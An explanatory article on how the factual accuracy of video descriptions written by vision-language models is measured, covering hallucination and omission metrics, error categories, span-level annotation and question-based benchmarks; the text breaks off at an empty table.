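# Measuring the Factual Accuracy of Video Descriptions Written by Vision-Language Models

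## What a video description model does and what accuracy means

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes text and images or video frames as input and produces text. Given a clip and an instruction to describe it, the model writes a few sentences or paragraphs about what happens on screen. Many papers call this text a caption, though "free description" is more exact because the model composes it rather than picking from a set of answers.

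A video description can report things that are not on screen or leave out things that are, and recent models still make both errors. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 1,144 one-paragraph descriptions of short clips, written by six models that were current in August 2026. Reviewers rejected 392 of the descriptions, about a third. Measuring these errors takes some care because two people can describe the same ten seconds in quite different words and both be right.

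### From frames to sentences

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, describe a typical video model as a chain of three parts. An encoder turns frames into lists of numbers that record their visual features. A connector converts those numbers into visual tokens, units that a language model can process alongside words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the user's instruction and writes the description one text token at a time, a text token being a word or a piece of one. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run, gives the last step as a product of probabilities, which in simplified notation is

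$$p(Y \mid V, I) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, I, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

where $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $I$ for the instruction and $y_j$ for the $j$-th of the $L$ tokens in the description $Y$. Each new token depends on the video, but also on everything the model has already written. No step in this procedure compares a finished sentence with the footage. Once the text has a woman filling a kettle in a kitchen, "pours a cup of tea" is a likely continuation whether or not any frame has tea in it.

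Most video models also build on image models and receive only a subset of a video's frames, as *HAS* (2026), a paper on choosing frames, points out. Selecting that subset is called frame sampling. *ARGUS*, a test of free description by Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, generally gave each model 16 frames per video because some of the models could not take more. Spread evenly over a 60-second clip, 16 frames are almost four seconds apart, so if a phone on the kitchen counter lights up for two seconds, it may do so entirely between two frames. An encoder cannot recover an event that appears only in unsampled frames, as Wu and colleagues point out.

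Models sample frames from a video mainly because processing every frame would take too many tokens. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models gives 258 tokens per frame at the higher resolution settings, so the full minute would take up 464,400 tokens, nearly half of the million that some of these models can process at once. By default, Gemini samples one frame per second, which the documentation says may lose detail in fast action. Several newer Gemini models offer a second mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of video to load and adjusts the frame rate. More detail can be lost after sampling. Connectors often compress the visual tokens to save space, and according to Wu and colleagues, this can erase small objects and short events even from frames that the encoder processed.

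A score therefore applies to a model together with its input settings. Khedia and colleagues let each model's provider set the sampling and resolution, and the number of input tokens per second of video varied twelvefold across the six models. Rawal and colleagues found that using more frames reduced invented details consistently in some models but erratically in others.

### What an error costs

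Factual errors probably matter most in audio description, the narration during gaps in the dialogue that tells blind and low-vision audiences what is on screen. A listener who is wrongly told that a character locked the door will follow the rest of the film believing it. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) asked professional describers to mark errors in AI-written audio description scripts for films, in Italian and German. The AI scripts had substantially more errors than human ones, and the two main problems were mistakes about characters and misrepresented or invented events.

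A sighted reader can catch such a mistake by looking at the video. *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study of AI assistants for blind and low-vision people, traces users' frustrations to designs that assume everyone can check the output by eye. People who cannot see the video often have to check an answer by asking the same system again. *ADCanvas* (2026) tested a tool that blind and low-vision creators use to write audio description. One participant asked the tool how a cake was baked, and the answer mentioned a microwave, which the draft script had not mentioned. The participant then asked whether a microwave was visible and learned that it was not shown at that point, where the baking instructions appeared as text on the screen.

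Two studies with photographs suggest how many errors get past readers in this position. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some errors concerned medication, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Newer models may make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but their readers are no better able to notice the errors that remain.

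Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable parts in descriptions of nine deliberately difficult images. With a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image and rated its reliability at 5.78 out of 7. When the researchers merged nine descriptions of the same image to show where they disagreed, the average rose to 2.62 flagged claims. Missing detail was the most common reason for suspecting a single description, accounting for 13 of the 24 claims flagged. This suggests that an invented detail fills the kind of gap that would otherwise have made the reader suspicious. Someone with a photo can take it again or try another app, which is hard to do for a line of narration halfway through a film.

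In video search and editing, software often acts on a description without a person reading it first. A search for an event will miss a clip if the description omits that event, and will return the wrong clip if the description invents it. Timing errors also matter. Khedia and colleagues describe a case where the description reads well but places an action three seconds too early or too late. A person skimming an archive would hardly mind, but an automatic editor would cut in the wrong place.

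Descriptions also serve as training data for video generators, which produce video from written prompts. Developers train these generators on clips paired with descriptions, many of them written by vision-language models. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from bad descriptions in an artificial world of letters moving across a black background, where every fact about every clip is known. They corrupted the descriptions by set amounts and trained 35 generators on the results. Leaving out 70% of the facts lowered image fidelity by 7.6 decibels. Making 70% of the stated facts wrong lowered it by 8.1 decibels, and most of that loss occurred as correctness fell from 99% to 95%. The paper recommends putting correctness before completeness. Real footage is far messier than moving letters, so the threshold may not carry over. *Building a Precise Video Language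 with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) provides some evidence that better descriptions also help on real footage. In that study, the generator Wan2.2 followed prompts better after training on descriptions from a specially trained model than on those from a general one.

### Counting both errors

A hallucination is a statement in a description that the video contradicts or does not support. This broad definition suits readers who cannot check for themselves. Some definitions are narrower. *Distorted or Fabricated?*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), counts only text that contradicts what is observable. If the kitchen clip neither supports nor contradicts the sentence "the woman is late for work", the sentence is a hallucination only under the broad definition.

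An omission is something that matters in the video but is missing from the description. The definition is limited to what matters because any second of footage contains more facts than anyone would want to read. Zheng and colleagues call full completeness "fundamentally ill-defined for real videos" because the desired level of detail varies. Counting omissions therefore requires first fixing a list of what a description should contain.

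Suppose a careful viewer draws up such a list for the 60-second kitchen clip. It has ten claims, a claim being one checkable statement:

1. A woman enters a kitchen.
2. She wears a green coat.
3. She fills a kettle.
4. She puts the kettle on the stove.
5. A dog sleeps under the table.
6. A phone lights up on the counter.
7. She reads a message on it.
8. She runs out of the room.
9. The kettle boils over.
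10. The burner stays on until the clip ends.

A model writes: "A woman in a green coat enters a kitchen, fills a kettle, puts it on the stove and pours a cup of tea." That makes five claims, of which four are true. Precision is the share of the description's claims that are true, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of the listed claims that the description contains, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. F1 combines the two:

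$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53$$

The ordinary average would be 0.60. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot make up for very poor recall with excellent precision. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) applies the same kind of claim-by-claim grading outside description, to paragraph-length answers about full-length films.

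Precision alone would be easy to game. Rawal and colleagues argue that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing an empty text. A model that wrote only "A woman enters a kitchen" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Recall alone would also be easy to game, because a model could cover all ten claims by listing everything that might happen in a kitchen. If that took 200 claims, its recall would be 100% and its precision 5%.

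Real models do tend to err on the side of leaving things out. ARGUS reports a hallucination cost and an omission cost, each on a scale where 0 is best and 100 is worst. A version of the open model LLaVA-Next-Video trained on preference data had a hallucination cost of 45, only four points worse than the best model in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its omission cost was 85, against about 60 for Gemini. A ranking by hallucination alone would have put a model that left out most of the video almost level with the leader. These models are long out of date, but ranking newer ones by hallucination alone can still mislead in the same way.

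F1 has flaws too. A description with 40% precision and 80% recall also gets 0.53, though it would serve a blind viewer much worse than the cautious one above. Simple counting treats all claims alike, so missing the sleeping dog lowers the score as much as missing the burner. It is better to report precision and recall separately, whatever else one reports.

### Fluency, style and usefulness

Accuracy in this sense is only one quality of a description, and others, most obviously fluency, can hide errors. Hallucinated text, as Huang and colleagues define it, is coherent and plausible, so good prose is no evidence of truth. Evaluators can label fluency and accuracy separately, as Rios and colleagues do with an error scheme that includes fluency and coherence errors alongside errors of content and character. Khedia and colleagues told their annotators to correct every material error and leave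 accurate wording unchanged, so how well a sentence is written should not affect whether they keep it.

Usefulness is harder to separate from accuracy because it overlaps with omission. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues complained that a description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, which the participant wanted to know. Every sentence in such a description can be true. Whether the missing dosage counts as an omission depends on whether the list of important details was written with that reader in mind. Other parts of usefulness lie outside precision and recall. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), which concerns descriptions of 3D models for blind makers, concludes from earlier research that description systems must also communicate their limitations. Audio description has to fit the pauses in a soundtrack.

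### References and judges

The ten-claim list is a small version of a reference description, a text that evaluators treat as the record of what the video shows. People usually write or correct this text. Evaluators compare a model's description with it by checking entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She fills a kettle and puts it on the stove" entails "she fills a kettle", but not the reverse. Rawal and colleagues check entailment in both directions. They count a sentence in the model's description as a hallucination if the human text does not entail it, and a sentence in the human text as an omission if the model's description does not entail it.

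A text judge is a language model that compares a description with a written reference, without access to the video. In ARGUS the judge is GPT-4o, which labels each sentence of the description as entailed, contradictory or undetermined. A text judge's verdicts can be no better than the reference. If a description mentions a clock on the kitchen wall and the reference doesn't, the judge cannot confirm the claim, even if the clock is in the video.

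A video judge is a vision-language model that takes the video itself as input and scores the description against it. Khedia and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a video judge to list the material defects in each description. A video judge can find the clock, but it has the same limits as the models it scores, including frame sampling, so the two seconds when the phone lights up can also fall between its frames.

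## Sorting the errors

Two descriptions of the kitchen clip can have the same precision but contain different kinds of errors. One wrongly says the woman is wearing a red coat. The other says the dog walks away, because the model mistook the camera's movement for the dog's. A reviewer needs a list of error types to tell them apart.

CaptionBench, the October 2026 evaluation by Khedia and colleagues, has a practical way of sorting errors. For each clip, every model wrote a one-paragraph overview and a timeline of short windows with start and end times. Annotators reviewed both, corrected descriptions by hand, and tagged each rejected text with the types of error in it, using definitions fixed before the work began.

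### Six working categories

The table gives the CaptionBench categories in simplified wording, with examples from the kitchen clip. The tests are adapted from one-line summaries in the paper, and the annotators did not see those summaries.

| Type | Definition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The text gets an observable fact wrong: a person, object, action, attribute, number or place | Can a reviewer point at a frame that shows otherwise? | "She wears a red coat." |
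| Important omission | A central event, or information needed to describe the content adequately, is missing | Would the text mislead someone who had nothing else to go on? | The text never mentions that the kettle boils over |
| Camera or shot misread as an event | The text treats camera motion, a zoom, a cut, framing or a reflection as something happening in the scene | Did the world move, or only the camera? | The camera pans past the table and the text has the dog walking away |
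| Unsupported inference | The text asserts an intention, emotion, identity, cause or relationship that the video does not support | Could any viewer check this from the footage alone? | "She is late for work." |
| Wrong order or timing | The text misstates the order, duration or repetition of events | Is the event right but the time wrong? | "She reads a message, then fills the kettle." |
| Wrong segmentation | A timed window merges separate events, misses a shot change or has times far from the event | Do the timestamps match where the events are? | One window covers both filling the kettle and its boiling over |

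The list has no separate category for an invented event, such as the cup of tea that the woman never pours. The closest fit is "factual error", which is therefore very broad. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, sort similar errors into eight more specific types: whether a thing exists, what kind of thing it is, how many there are, what it looks like, where it is, what it does, order, and the camera. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also has eight types, but they include the overall setting, such as a hospital described as a school.

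The definition of a camera error varies slightly between lists. Chen, Mahmood and Dras include a mistake about the camera itself, in which the model describes a zoom out as a zoom in. The CaptionBench definition covers camera work that the model mistakes for an event in the scene.

Finer error types give a developer more detail, but they also give reviewers more chances to disagree. The two human reviewers in the study by Chen, Mahmood and Dras chose the same type 96.6% of the time. However, each false statement they saw was made by changing a single detail of a true one, so the correct type was usually obvious. Errors in real descriptions are often harder to classify.

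### When one misreading spoils several sentences

One CaptionBench clip, 9.4 seconds long, shows small dark balls on a white surface while the camera moves forward. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the camera to be still at first and then to be panning right. Objects drift outwards in the frame as a camera approaches them. With the camera supposedly still, the balls themselves had to be rolling towards the foreground, and that is what the model wrote. In the annotator's correction they jitter, bounce and roll towards the background. (The correction still has the camera panning, which doesn't fit the paper's account of a forward movement. People can evidently find camera motion hard to pin down too.)

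The misread camera caused errors in the overview and in all three windows of the timeline, so the annotator rejected all four. The same mistake therefore counts once if the unit of review is the overview and three times if it is the window. The annotator also tagged it as both a factual error and a camera error, although the instructions were to tag a factual error caused by a misread camera as a camera error only. The same double tagging appears in 92 of the 305 windows with a camera tag.

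The other case is a 10.6-second clip of someone cleaning a tiled wall, with a cloth in the left hand and a green bottle in the right. Gemini 3.1 Pro described two people, one holding the cloth and one holding the bottle, squeezing and twisting the fabric together. The correction changed 58 of the overview's 77 words. The annotator tagged only a factual error, though the description also leaves out the wiping, the main action in the clip. Mistaking two hands for two people lowered both precision and recall.

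Both cases suggest that a review form should record the original misreading once and count the spoiled claims or windows separately. A developer fixing the model mostly needs to know what caused the errors. The number of spoiled claims is closer to what a reader experiences.

### Misdescribed, invented or impossible to confirm

Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into dynamic distortion and content fabrication. In dynamic distortion, the people and events are in the video, but the model gets their order, duration or number of repetitions wrong, or merges two people or two scenes into one. In content fabrication, the video has no clear visual evidence for the claim. The model has inferred an action from an object or a setting, or has relied on the soundtrack over the picture. Their borderline example is the output "The person is STANDING UP." This is a distortion if the video shows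 the person sitting down, because the model has reversed a real movement, and a fabrication if the person never changes position.

An older division, used in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), separates "intrinsic" statements, which the source contradicts, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source can neither support nor contradict. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this division to video.

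The two divisions are easy to confuse, partly because the older terms have changed meaning. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which covers document summaries, intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information from the document and extrinsic ones ignore the document. These categories are close to distortion and fabrication. The 2022 definitions classify the cup of tea differently. The claim is a fabrication because the pouring never happens. But if the woman is in full view the whole time she is in the kitchen, the video also contradicts the claim, so it is intrinsic. If she is out of frame for ten seconds, nobody can rule out the tea, so the same claim is extrinsic.

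| Error in the kitchen clip | CaptionBench category | Distorted or fabricated? | Contradicted or unconfirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red coat instead of green | Factual error | Not covered | Contradicted |
| Message read before the kettle is filled | Wrong order or timing | Distorted | Contradicted |
| Dog walks away during a camera pan | Camera misread as an event | Could be either | Contradicted |
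| Woman pours tea | Factual error | Fabricated | Depends on what is in view |
| Woman is late for work | Unsupported inference | Fabricated | Unconfirmed |
| Boiling over left out | Important omission | Not covered | Not covered |

The schemes agree most on errors in the order of events. Huang and colleagues' classification does not cover the mistake about the coat because it includes only errors that arise from time, motion and sound, and excludes those that a still image could also produce. Neither two-way division covers omissions, since both classify only what the model wrote.

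The dog could be a distortion or a fabrication. Its position in the frame does change, which looks like a distortion, but it takes no steps, which looks like a fabrication. Huang and colleagues describe their classes as mutually exclusive, but a study of still images gives some reason to doubt this. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to separate inventions (things absent from the image) from mischaracterizations (things present but wrongly described). Confusing the two was one of the main ways annotators departed from the label that a writer or an AI judge had assigned.

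In the cleaning clip, for example, "squeezing and twisting the fabric" could be a poor description of wiping a wall or an invented action, depending on how similar two actions must be before one counts as a version of the other. It is probably easier to agree on whether the video contradicts a claim or merely fails to support it. Recording that distinction alongside the six categories would keep most of what is useful in the older division.

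### Mood, identity and background detail

Some claims, most commonly those about mood, are hard to place under any scheme. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* criticises a set of descriptions written by GPT-4V without human checking for phrases such as "reflective ambiance" and "warm atmosphere", which viewers of the same video may not agree with. No frame confirms or refutes "warm atmosphere", so a strict reviewer would tag it as an unsupported inference.

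The same applies to claims about motive. The kitchen clip supports "she reads a message and runs out of the room" but not "she runs out because of the message", although most viewers would assume so. Whether a claim about emotion is an error also depends on what counts as evidence. Huang and colleagues treat it as an error if a model calls a neutral face excited because the voice sounds upbeat. But for a description of the whole video, including sound, the voice seems like good evidence. Reviewers need to know in advance whether the soundtrack counts as evidence.

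Annotators also need a rule for hedged wording. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark unverifiable claims as hallucinations but to leave expressions of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", unmarked. That seems right for "she looks worried", but the same rule would also leave "she appears to pour a cup of tea" unmarked when the video clearly shows her doing something else. A safer rule would excuse hedged interpretations and still count hedged mistakes about visible facts as errors.

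Claims drawn from outside knowledge raise a different problem because they may be true. If a model recognises an actor whom nothing on screen identifies, CaptionBench counts the name as an unsupported inference. Wang and colleagues tested a related kind of error by cutting the final step from instructional videos and asking models about it. The missing step belongs to the task but isn't in the edited video. They note that such additions are unwelcome in a summary and more acceptable in conversation. A film description without any character names would be hard to follow. The simplest solution is to include the cast list in the permitted evidence, so that a correct name counts as supported and a wrong one as a factual error.

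The distinction between background and essential detail matters mainly for omissions. CaptionBench annotators did not mark missing detail that was optional, so a description of the kitchen clip could probably leave out the sleeping dog but could not leave out the burner. A description that called the dog a cat would still contain a false statement.

### Frequency and severity

A count of errors by type does not show how severe each type is. In the CaptionBench timelines, omissions were more common than camera errors, affecting 17.9% of descriptions compared with 12.8%. But 21.6% of the window corrections for camera errors were near-total rewrites, compared with 5.5% for omissions, so more descriptions needed a near-total rewrite because of camera errors.

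Khedia and colleagues estimated each error's severity from the size of its correction because their annotators did not record severity. They acknowledge that this is only a rough measure. Changing "the burner is on" to "the burner is off" takes one word, but that error could matter more than anything else in the text.

In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared errors made by edits of equal size. They showed 25 people Chinese descriptions of photographs, each made wrong by changing a single character, and asked them to rate the quality from 0 to 100. When people could see the photograph, descriptions with the wrong gender averaged about 25, those with the wrong clothing colour about 33, and those with the wrong age or type of clothing about 53. This ranking may not be stable. In a similar experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues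 (2020), people judged colour errors the most severe, ahead of gender errors.

Severity also depends on what the description is for. *GTASA* (2026), a project on training and testing video models, instructs its AI judges to treat missing people as the worst error, followed by missing actions, then misidentified actions or objects. This ranks omissions as more severe than false statements. Zheng and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for training video generators.

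For these reasons, a reviewer should record the type of each error and, in a separate field, how serious it is for the intended use. Anyone with different priorities can then reweight the same records, whereas a single combined score would hide the choice of weights.

### Marking the exact words

Reviewers must also decide how much text each error label covers. In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) had people check descriptions from older captioning systems and found factual errors in 87.8% of paragraphs, 57.0% of sentences and 15.2% of words. All three figures describe the same texts, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it counts.

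Span-level marking identifies which words or phrases are wrong. Nakada, Munakata and colleagues (2025) used it to build the HLVC dataset in *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*. They ran two models on 2,000 videos to get 4,000 one-sentence descriptions. Annotators first decided whether a description contained a hallucination, then marked each wrong span, and finally corrected the description by replacing or deleting as little as possible. The dataset has 1,167 video-description pairs, each with at least one marked error.

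In one example, a model writes that a man is playing the drums in the school, but the drummer is a woman and the location is impossible to make out. A sentence-level label would mark the whole description as wrong, while span marking flags only "man" and "in the school". Nakada and colleagues call the wrong gender "contradictory" and the school "invented". They use "invented" for claims that can't be confirmed from the video, whereas Mickus and colleagues use "invention" for things that are not in the image.

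Annotators agree less when they label smaller units of text. On one of the two video collections that Liu and Wan used, agreement fell from 0.741 for paragraphs to 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, three annotators all labelled a model's claim that a black sheep was grazing as an invention, but they marked different parts of the answer. One marked four short spans, another marked two longer ones and the third marked the entire answer.

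Scoring rules for automatic detectors have to allow for this. Nakada and colleagues used a strict rule, which requires a detector to mark exactly the same words as the annotator, and a partial rule, which requires only one shared token. Their best detector, a version of VideoLLaMA3 trained for the task, scored 30.1% under the strict rule and 45.6% under the partial rule. Every description in the test contained an error, so these scores don't measure how often the detector would flag an entirely correct description.

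Marking spans of text works better for a wrong colour or place than for events in the wrong order. If a description says "she reads a message, then fills the kettle" and the two events happened in the opposite order, an annotator could reasonably mark "then", either clause or the whole sentence. An omission has no words to mark, so reviewers have to record it in a separate list, with the time of the missing event.

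## Choosing between questions about a video and free description

Marking every error in a free description takes people a long time, so many researchers test video models with questions instead. The model confirms or rejects a statement, ranks existing descriptions, or labels their sentences true or false. These tasks measure whether a model recognises a fact that someone has already put into words. To describe a video, the model must also choose which facts to report, and it often does this much less well.

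### Paired yes/no questions

VideoHallucer, by Wang and colleagues, asks two questions about the same video, one about something it shows and one about something it doesn't. In one pair, about a video on making a Waldorf salad, the questions are whether the video includes dicing the apples (yes) and whether it includes chilling the dish (no). A model gets credit only if both answers are right, so random guessing earns 25%.

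Scoring the questions in pairs exposes models that answer yes to almost everything. In Wang and colleagues' results, the open model Video-LLaVA got 95.1% of the first questions right but only 20.3% of the second. Its average of about 58% is slightly better than chance, but it got both questions right in only 17.8% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o got 53.3% of pairs right and people got 85%, so some of the pairs are probably ambiguous.

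*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses videos and questions chosen to exploit a model's expectations. In one clip, a woman on a paddle board falls into the water, and the model is asked whether any accident or anything unexpected happened. The model also has to write a free description of most of the videos, which lets researchers compare the two formats on the same footage. *NOAH* (2025) also combines description with questions about existence, timing and narrative.

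### Ranking descriptions and checking their sentences

*VidHal* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2026) gives a model several descriptions of one video and asks it to order them by how much invented content each contains. For the kitchen clip, the options might be "she puts a kettle on the stove", "she puts a saucepan on the stove" and "she puts a saucepan in the fridge". The model either ranks all the descriptions at once or compares them two at a time. When it compares pairs, it can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some pairs contain two false descriptions, so the model can't order every pair just by looking for the true one.

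Ranking suits a developer who wants a model to pick the best of several drafts. It doesn't measure the error rate of the descriptions a model writes, since a model could rank every set correctly and still write poor ones. The correct order also depends on which errors are worse, and people do not always agree about that.

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models check video descriptions sentence by sentence. The researchers collected 500 videos, from 4 seconds to 90 minutes long, and had five models describe each one, producing about 64,000 sentences. Annotators labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and the researchers dropped the unknowns. The tested model receives the video and a whole description and labels every sentence. In one example, a person opens a door and then sits down, but the description says the door opens after the person sits,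 so the model should mark that sentence false. The false sentences are errors the describing models made, not alterations by researchers.

The human labels also provide an error rate for free description. Gemini 3 Flash got at least one sentence wrong in 91.1% of its descriptions, and on average 24.1% of the sentences in each description were wrong. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 26.5%, and the other three models averaged between 39.5% and 44.9%. The labels are open to dispute, since annotators agreed 76.4% of the time and the researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

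The models did poorly as checkers. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that were false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the model flagged.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with sound | 54.7% | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.3% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.4% | 19.6% | 21.7% |

Kim and colleagues calculated each figure per description and then averaged, so F1 can't be derived from the other two columns. Even the best model missed most of the errors. About 35% of the sentences in an average description were false, so a rule that flags every sentence would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 35% and an average F1 between 35% and 52%. Gemini 3 Flash clearly beats this rule on precision but not on F1.

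Models were worse still at checking their own descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score was above 40% on other models' descriptions and 21.9% on its own. Kim and colleagues attribute this to models' bias towards accepting their own sentences. Combining Gemini's verdicts with GPT-5 mini's raised the score only to 25.1%, so Gemini's errors may instead be hard for any model to spot. Bias seems more likely for Qwen3-VL 32B, whose score on its own descriptions rose from 5.3% to 26.2% with a second model's help.

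### Questions put to a finished description

*VCapsBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines free description with a fixed list of questions. The model describes the video without seeing the questions. A text judge then reads only the description and answers each of about 19 questions with "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". For a clip of a suburban street, one question is whether there is a stop sign. A description that mentions the sign earns a point, and one that denies there is a sign counts as wrong. If the description leaves this out, the judge should answer "unanswerable", which records an omission.

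This method measures separately how much a description covers and how much of that is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions covered 86.5% of the questions, and 14.6% of the resulting answers were wrong. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the figures were 54.7% and 17.5%. Across all ten models, coverage ranged from 55% to 87%, while the error rate stayed between 15% and 22%. Gemini's lead may be somewhat inflated because its descriptions helped to generate the questions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and because it was also the text judge for these figures.

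A fixed list of questions can detect only the inventions that someone thought to ask about. If no question about the kitchen clip mentions tea, the cup of tea goes unnoticed. Most of the correct answers in VCapsBench are yes, which leaves few chances to catch an invention. Descriptions can also lose points for harmless omissions. In the published example, six of the eight descriptions lost a point for not making clear whether the stop sign is octagonal. *CapProbe* (2026), a similar test for photographs, warns that a "not mentioned" option separates omissions from inventions only approximately, because the result depends on the judge.

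### Answering without using the video

Questions about a video can reveal their own answers. Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a subset of VideoHallucer's question pairs as text, without the videos, and it got 32.52% right, compared with 25% by chance. The overall advantage is modest, but in one category the score was 61.33%. In one pair, for example, the questions are whether the video has us put the corn dogs in the oil (yes) and whether it has us fry a potato until golden brown (no). Anyone who knows that a corn dog is a battered sausage could answer both without watching the video.

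Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested this reliance on text. They paired a black screen with prompts that suggested the usual order of steps in a recipe and asked, for example, which action came last in the video. People always gave the right response, that the video was blank, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 8.5% of the time. When a real video showed the steps in an unusual order, Gemini got 69.1% right, compared with 94.9% for people. GPT-5-nano did better on black screens (56.3%) than on reordered videos (24.5%), so a model can detect that a video is blank and still make little use of a real one.

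Leading questions make the problem worse. The researchers also had a supposed video expert make a false claim and ask whether it was true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9% and Qwen3-VL 235B 41.0%. They then measured how much Qwen2.5-VL 7B's next-token predictions changed when random noise replaced the footage. The change was 1.98 after a neutral question but only 0.10 after a leading one, where 0 means no change, so the model almost ignored the video when the question was leading.

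*INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) ran related checks on 14 models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of its 9,800 questions are about what is on screen, while others, such as whether the steps of a procedure are in a sensible order, also need outside knowledge. Each model answers first with the original video and then with altered versions. Some alterations, such as blur and noise, make the picture worse. Others add false evidence, such as a subtitle about closing a door over footage of someone opening it. For questions that depend on the order of events, *INFACT* also shuffles or reverses the frames.

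| Questions about what is on screen | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no video | 30.5% | 29.5% |
| Correct with the original video | 68.7% | 78.4% |
| Correct answers lost after adding subtitles | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Correct answers kept after shuffling or reversing the frames | 68.2% | 46.3% |

The last row should be close to zero, because changing the order makes the original answer wrong. On the order questions that need outside knowledge, eight of the open models never changed a correct answer. Those questions are only about whether a procedure is correct, so a model that always gives the same reply would also get this result.

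Accuracy on the original videos still had a correlation of 0.98 with reliability on the altered ones across the 14 models. Ordinary question scores may therefore rank models reasonably well but exaggerate how much the models rely on the order of events.

Expectations can also affect free description. Sethuraman and colleagues played a video of a burning candle backwards, so that the wax rose and the candle re-formed, and a model described an ordinary candle melting. But an instruction to describe the video at least does not suggest an answer.

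### Recognising a fact and reporting it

Rawal and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-OneVision 7B correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon but described two when writing freely. EventHallusion compared the two tasks on a larger scale. GPT-4o answered 91.93% of the yes/no questions correctly, but only 48.01% of its descriptions matched the event that annotators had recorded. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 80.44% and 43.38%.

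The raw comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The yes/no score includes a group of videos with no description task, and GPT-4o got all of those questions right. Without them, its score falls to about 89%. A standard correction for lucky guesses lowers it further to about 78%, which is still 30 points above the score for descriptions. Some of those 30 points probably arise because asking whether anything unexpected happened tells the model what to look for, whereas a description can fail simply by leaving the event out.

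*What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called "know but cannot tell", which counts facts that a model gets right when asked but does not convey in its description.

The gap can also mislead someone choosing a model. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, video-SALMONN 2+ 72B scored 79.7% on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test, second to Gemini 3 Flash. But 44.9% of the sentences in its descriptions were false, the highest share among the five models that wrote descriptions. Qwen3-VL 32B scored slightly lower on Video-MME, at 76.6%, and had far fewer false sentences. Results can also differ between question tests. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) reports that a system called EVA had the best results on two tests of video understanding but did poorly on VideoHallucer's hallucination questions.

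One reason may be that a single question often concerns only a small part of a video. Kim and colleagues sampled 30 videos per test and estimated that a person would need to see 3.4% of the running time for Video-MME and 54.0% for VidOmni-Bench.

### What questions do better

Question tests are cheap and easy to repeat. To score a yes/no answer, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compare its first word with the answer key, so they need no judge. Their description scores depend on a judge, originally GPT-4o. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) used the newer gpt-5.6-luna for the same test. Description scores, unlike yes/no scores, could therefore differ between the two papers because of the judge as well as the models.

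Questions also let evaluators choose exactly which fact to test. If a safety team wants to know whether a model can tell if a burner is still on, it can ask about the burner in several hundred clips and calculate an error rate. Free descriptions would mention the burner only some of the time, and those that omitted it would not show whether the model could tell.

Careful design can remove many of the questions whose wording reveals the answer. Yang and colleagues filtered out questions that language models could answer from text alone, and none of their 14 models then got more than 31% right without the video.

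### Matching the test to the decision

The best rule is to test the model on the task it will be used for. If it will write descriptions, the main test should be free description.

| Decision | Main test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
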